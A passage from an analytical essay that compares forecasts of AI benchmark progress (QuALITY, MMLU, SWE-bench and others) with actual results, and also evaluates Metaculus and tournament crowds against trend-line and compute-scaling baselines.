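But the verdicts can differ even if both contests used 69.7, because each verdict is relative to that contest's own forecasts. The superforecasters' 20.1% would then mean that their median was below 69.7, compared with 80.6 on Metaculus. Such a gap is plausible because the tournament closed in October 2022, when the best entry on the leaderboard had 54.7% accuracy on the hard questions, or 39.6 on the SAT-style scale. Metaculus's forecasters could revise until the start of 2025, long after GPT-4 had changed expectations.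 Both tournament groups also had lower medians for 2024 on MMLU and MATH than Metaculus did in August 2023.

The difference in forecasters and dates is therefore the most likely explanation, and a difference in measure may have contributed. Models read long passages better by 2024 than the superforecasters had expected in 2022, but scored worse than the Metaculus crowd later expected. The experts barely underestimated performance on QuALITY, since 43.5% puts the result only slightly above the middle of their forecast.

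The Metaculus result may also understate what models could do. The top score was already 69.3 in June 2023 and rose by only 0.4 points over the next fifteen months, while models improved a great deal on other tests. QuALITY's leaderboard, like SuperGLUE's, includes only systems that somebody submitted. It lists one promising result from Anthropic without a rank because Anthropic used the development set instead of the test set. Forecasters who expected about 80 may have judged the models correctly but overestimated the chance that someone would submit the answers.

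### MMLU questions left open

The forecasts for MMLU in June 2024 and June 2025 should have been simple to check. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* carefully defines the result as the highest score achieved by the deadline and reported in a paper or through a lab's official channels. The model needn't be public, but it must not have been trained specifically on MMLU's data. Metaculus uses a named leaderboard to settle doubts about whether a score counts.

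The last deadline passed on 30 June 2025. In November 2025, Metaculus still listed the group of questions as waiting to be resolved, with a median of 94.6 for the remaining forecast.

Unlike the few-shot question on SuperGLUE, this question doesn't require a new test. Gemini Ultra's 90.04% from December 2023 sets a minimum for both dates, provided it was eligible. A checker could search announcements and papers from before each deadline for anything higher. The rule about training data is difficult to check because most companies don't publish what they train on. The checker would have to accept the companies' own statements or rely on the leaderboard.

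Even with an official answer, small misses would mean little so close to the maximum score. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, and its team relabelled 5,700 questions across all subjects because the errors noticeably changed models' scores. Virology is an extreme case, but if a few percent of MMLU's answer key is wrong overall, a model that scored 92 might be as good as one forecast to score 94.6.

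Two other MMLU questions had no verdict either. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) was still open in November 2025, with a median forecast of 5 January 2026, although the best average score had passed 90% almost two years earlier. This may have been an oversight, depending on what the question counts as competency. In September 2025, Metaculus annulled the other question, which asked when a Chinese developer would beat GPT-4's few-shot score, so its 64 forecasters received no score.

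Metaculus's record on MMLU therefore leaves out the later dates, when the test was nearly saturated and forecasters were more likely to have overestimated progress. Judging them only by the resolved results, from 2022 and 2023, means judging them on the two years of fastest improvement.

### Benchmarks and other signs of progress

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions in four categories: benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

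The crowd's forecasts showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as they had in the 2016 survey of researchers. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by too little to rule out chance.

One interpretation is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto has reasonable doubts about this. The computing questions were largely about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers published in six months depends on when conferences set their deadlines. In these categories, the crowd may have misjudged supercomputers and publishing habits, which has little bearing on AI. The finding about benchmarks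 doesn't have that problem, but it mixes text with images, so it isn't specific to language.

The crowd's accuracy was poor. Prieto uses a logarithmic score, where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0. The crowd's forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. Prize money evidently didn't help much, although the questions may have been harder than usual.

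Forecasts made more than a year ahead did no worse than those made a few months ahead. The largest misses weren't cases like MATH, where a paper appeared just before the deadline. When results fell short of the crowd's median forecast, they were more often below its 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Most of these questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Participants in an earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, scored much better (1.77 on numerical questions) and showed no bias. That tournament had only 34 resolved questions, too few to analyze the benchmark questions separately.

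### People against trend lines

A forecaster should at least beat a simple rule. The persuasion tournament used two, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Across the 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

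The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how the rules perform on benchmarks, where scores can change very fast. MMLU is a better guide to how they perform on a language test. The table below uses several rules to forecast the top MMLU score in June 2023 from only the scores known in June 2022, and compares each forecast with the 86.4% that GPT-4 reached.

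| Method | Forecast | Difference from result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.5% | −18.9 |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| S-curve from September 2020 | 78% | −8 |
| Straight line from September 2020 | 80% | −6 |
| S-curve from August 2021 | 86% | −1 |
| Straight line from August 2021 | 93% | +7 |

The straight lines add the same number of points each month. The S-curves add the same amount each month to the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score, so they flatten as they approach 100%. Both run from 44% to the 67.5% score of June 2022. The lines and curves have different start dates, because the record was 44% both when the test came out and when Steinhardt's contest began.

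All four trend lines beat Hypermind's paid forecasters. But they range over 15 points, and nobody in 2022 could have known that the S-curve from August 2021 would do best. If extended another year, the straight line from August 2021 passes 100%, which is impossible. A person still has to choose the starting date and shape of each trend line.

A trend line would also have failed badly a year earlier. In August 2021 the record hadn't moved since the test's release, so extending it would have predicted about 44% for June 2022. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 57.1%, which was much closer to the 67.5% reached. The trend line was more accurate than the forecasters only after the record had started to rise.

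Trend lines can also plot progress against computing power instead of time. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden fitted a curve to each group of benchmark tasks, using results for the eight models of different sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The curves related a model's score to how well it predicted the next word of ordinary text. Researchers already had formulas for how that ability improves with more computation, so Finnveden could estimate roughly how much computation a given score would require. By this estimate, scores near the maximum would require at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, and more likely 100,000 times or more.

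Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, provided a test of the trend in April 2022. Finnveden found that PaLM's average performance across the groups of tasks was on the trend. It was above the trend line for SuperGLUE, on the line for reading tasks, and below the lines for Winograd-style and question-answering tasks. Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because weighting every group equally was arbitrary.

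David Owen's 2024 study, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, examined this pattern with more models. Owen predicted scores for models with ten times more computation. The predictions were typically off by 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for single tasks. Most forecasting questions name a single test, which is harder to predict than an average. Question writers who want to know whether people foresaw progress in language, rather than the quirks of one dataset, would do better to ask about an average over many tests.

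These methods predict what score a given amount of computation will produce, but not when somebody will pay for that computation. The persuasion tournament's participants were probably far off on spending too. Cotra reports that both of its groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra thought a run would probably cross $1 billion by 2025. Someone who combined an excellent curve with the groups' spending forecast would have predicted high scores many years too late. Better methods can also make a curve too pessimistic, because later models may need less computation to reach the same score.

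### Did forecasters still expect too little in 2025 and 2026?

Later contests mostly dropped language tests because the leading models were already near the maximum score. We can still use these contests to check whether people learned from the misses of 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025.

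| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far more accurate than Hypermind's in 2021. Two were almost exact and one was too high. Forecasters correctly predicted large gains, although the results on Cybench and OSWorld were still well above the median forecasts. Those who saw the survey a few weeks after it opened had more information, because OpenAI's o3 model had by then raised the scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

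The people who took part weren't typical either. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half of the participants expected that machines would be able to do every job better than people by 2030. A group that expects rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress, so their success doesn't show that superforecasters or ordinary researchers had corrected their earlier error.

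Even this group badly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenues of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been much too pessimistic about revenue, but somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. Prieto found the reverse in the earlier tournament, where the crowd underestimated benchmarks and, if anything, overestimated the economic indicators.

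Cotra made new forecasts in January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that by early March one of them, about how long a software task AI could complete, already looked clearly too cautious. By the summer, a second forecast, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, also seemed wrong, though this was less clear on closer inspection. Cotra was checking these forecasts five months early, so, as with the questions in Dillon's study, the ones that were too cautious would show up first.
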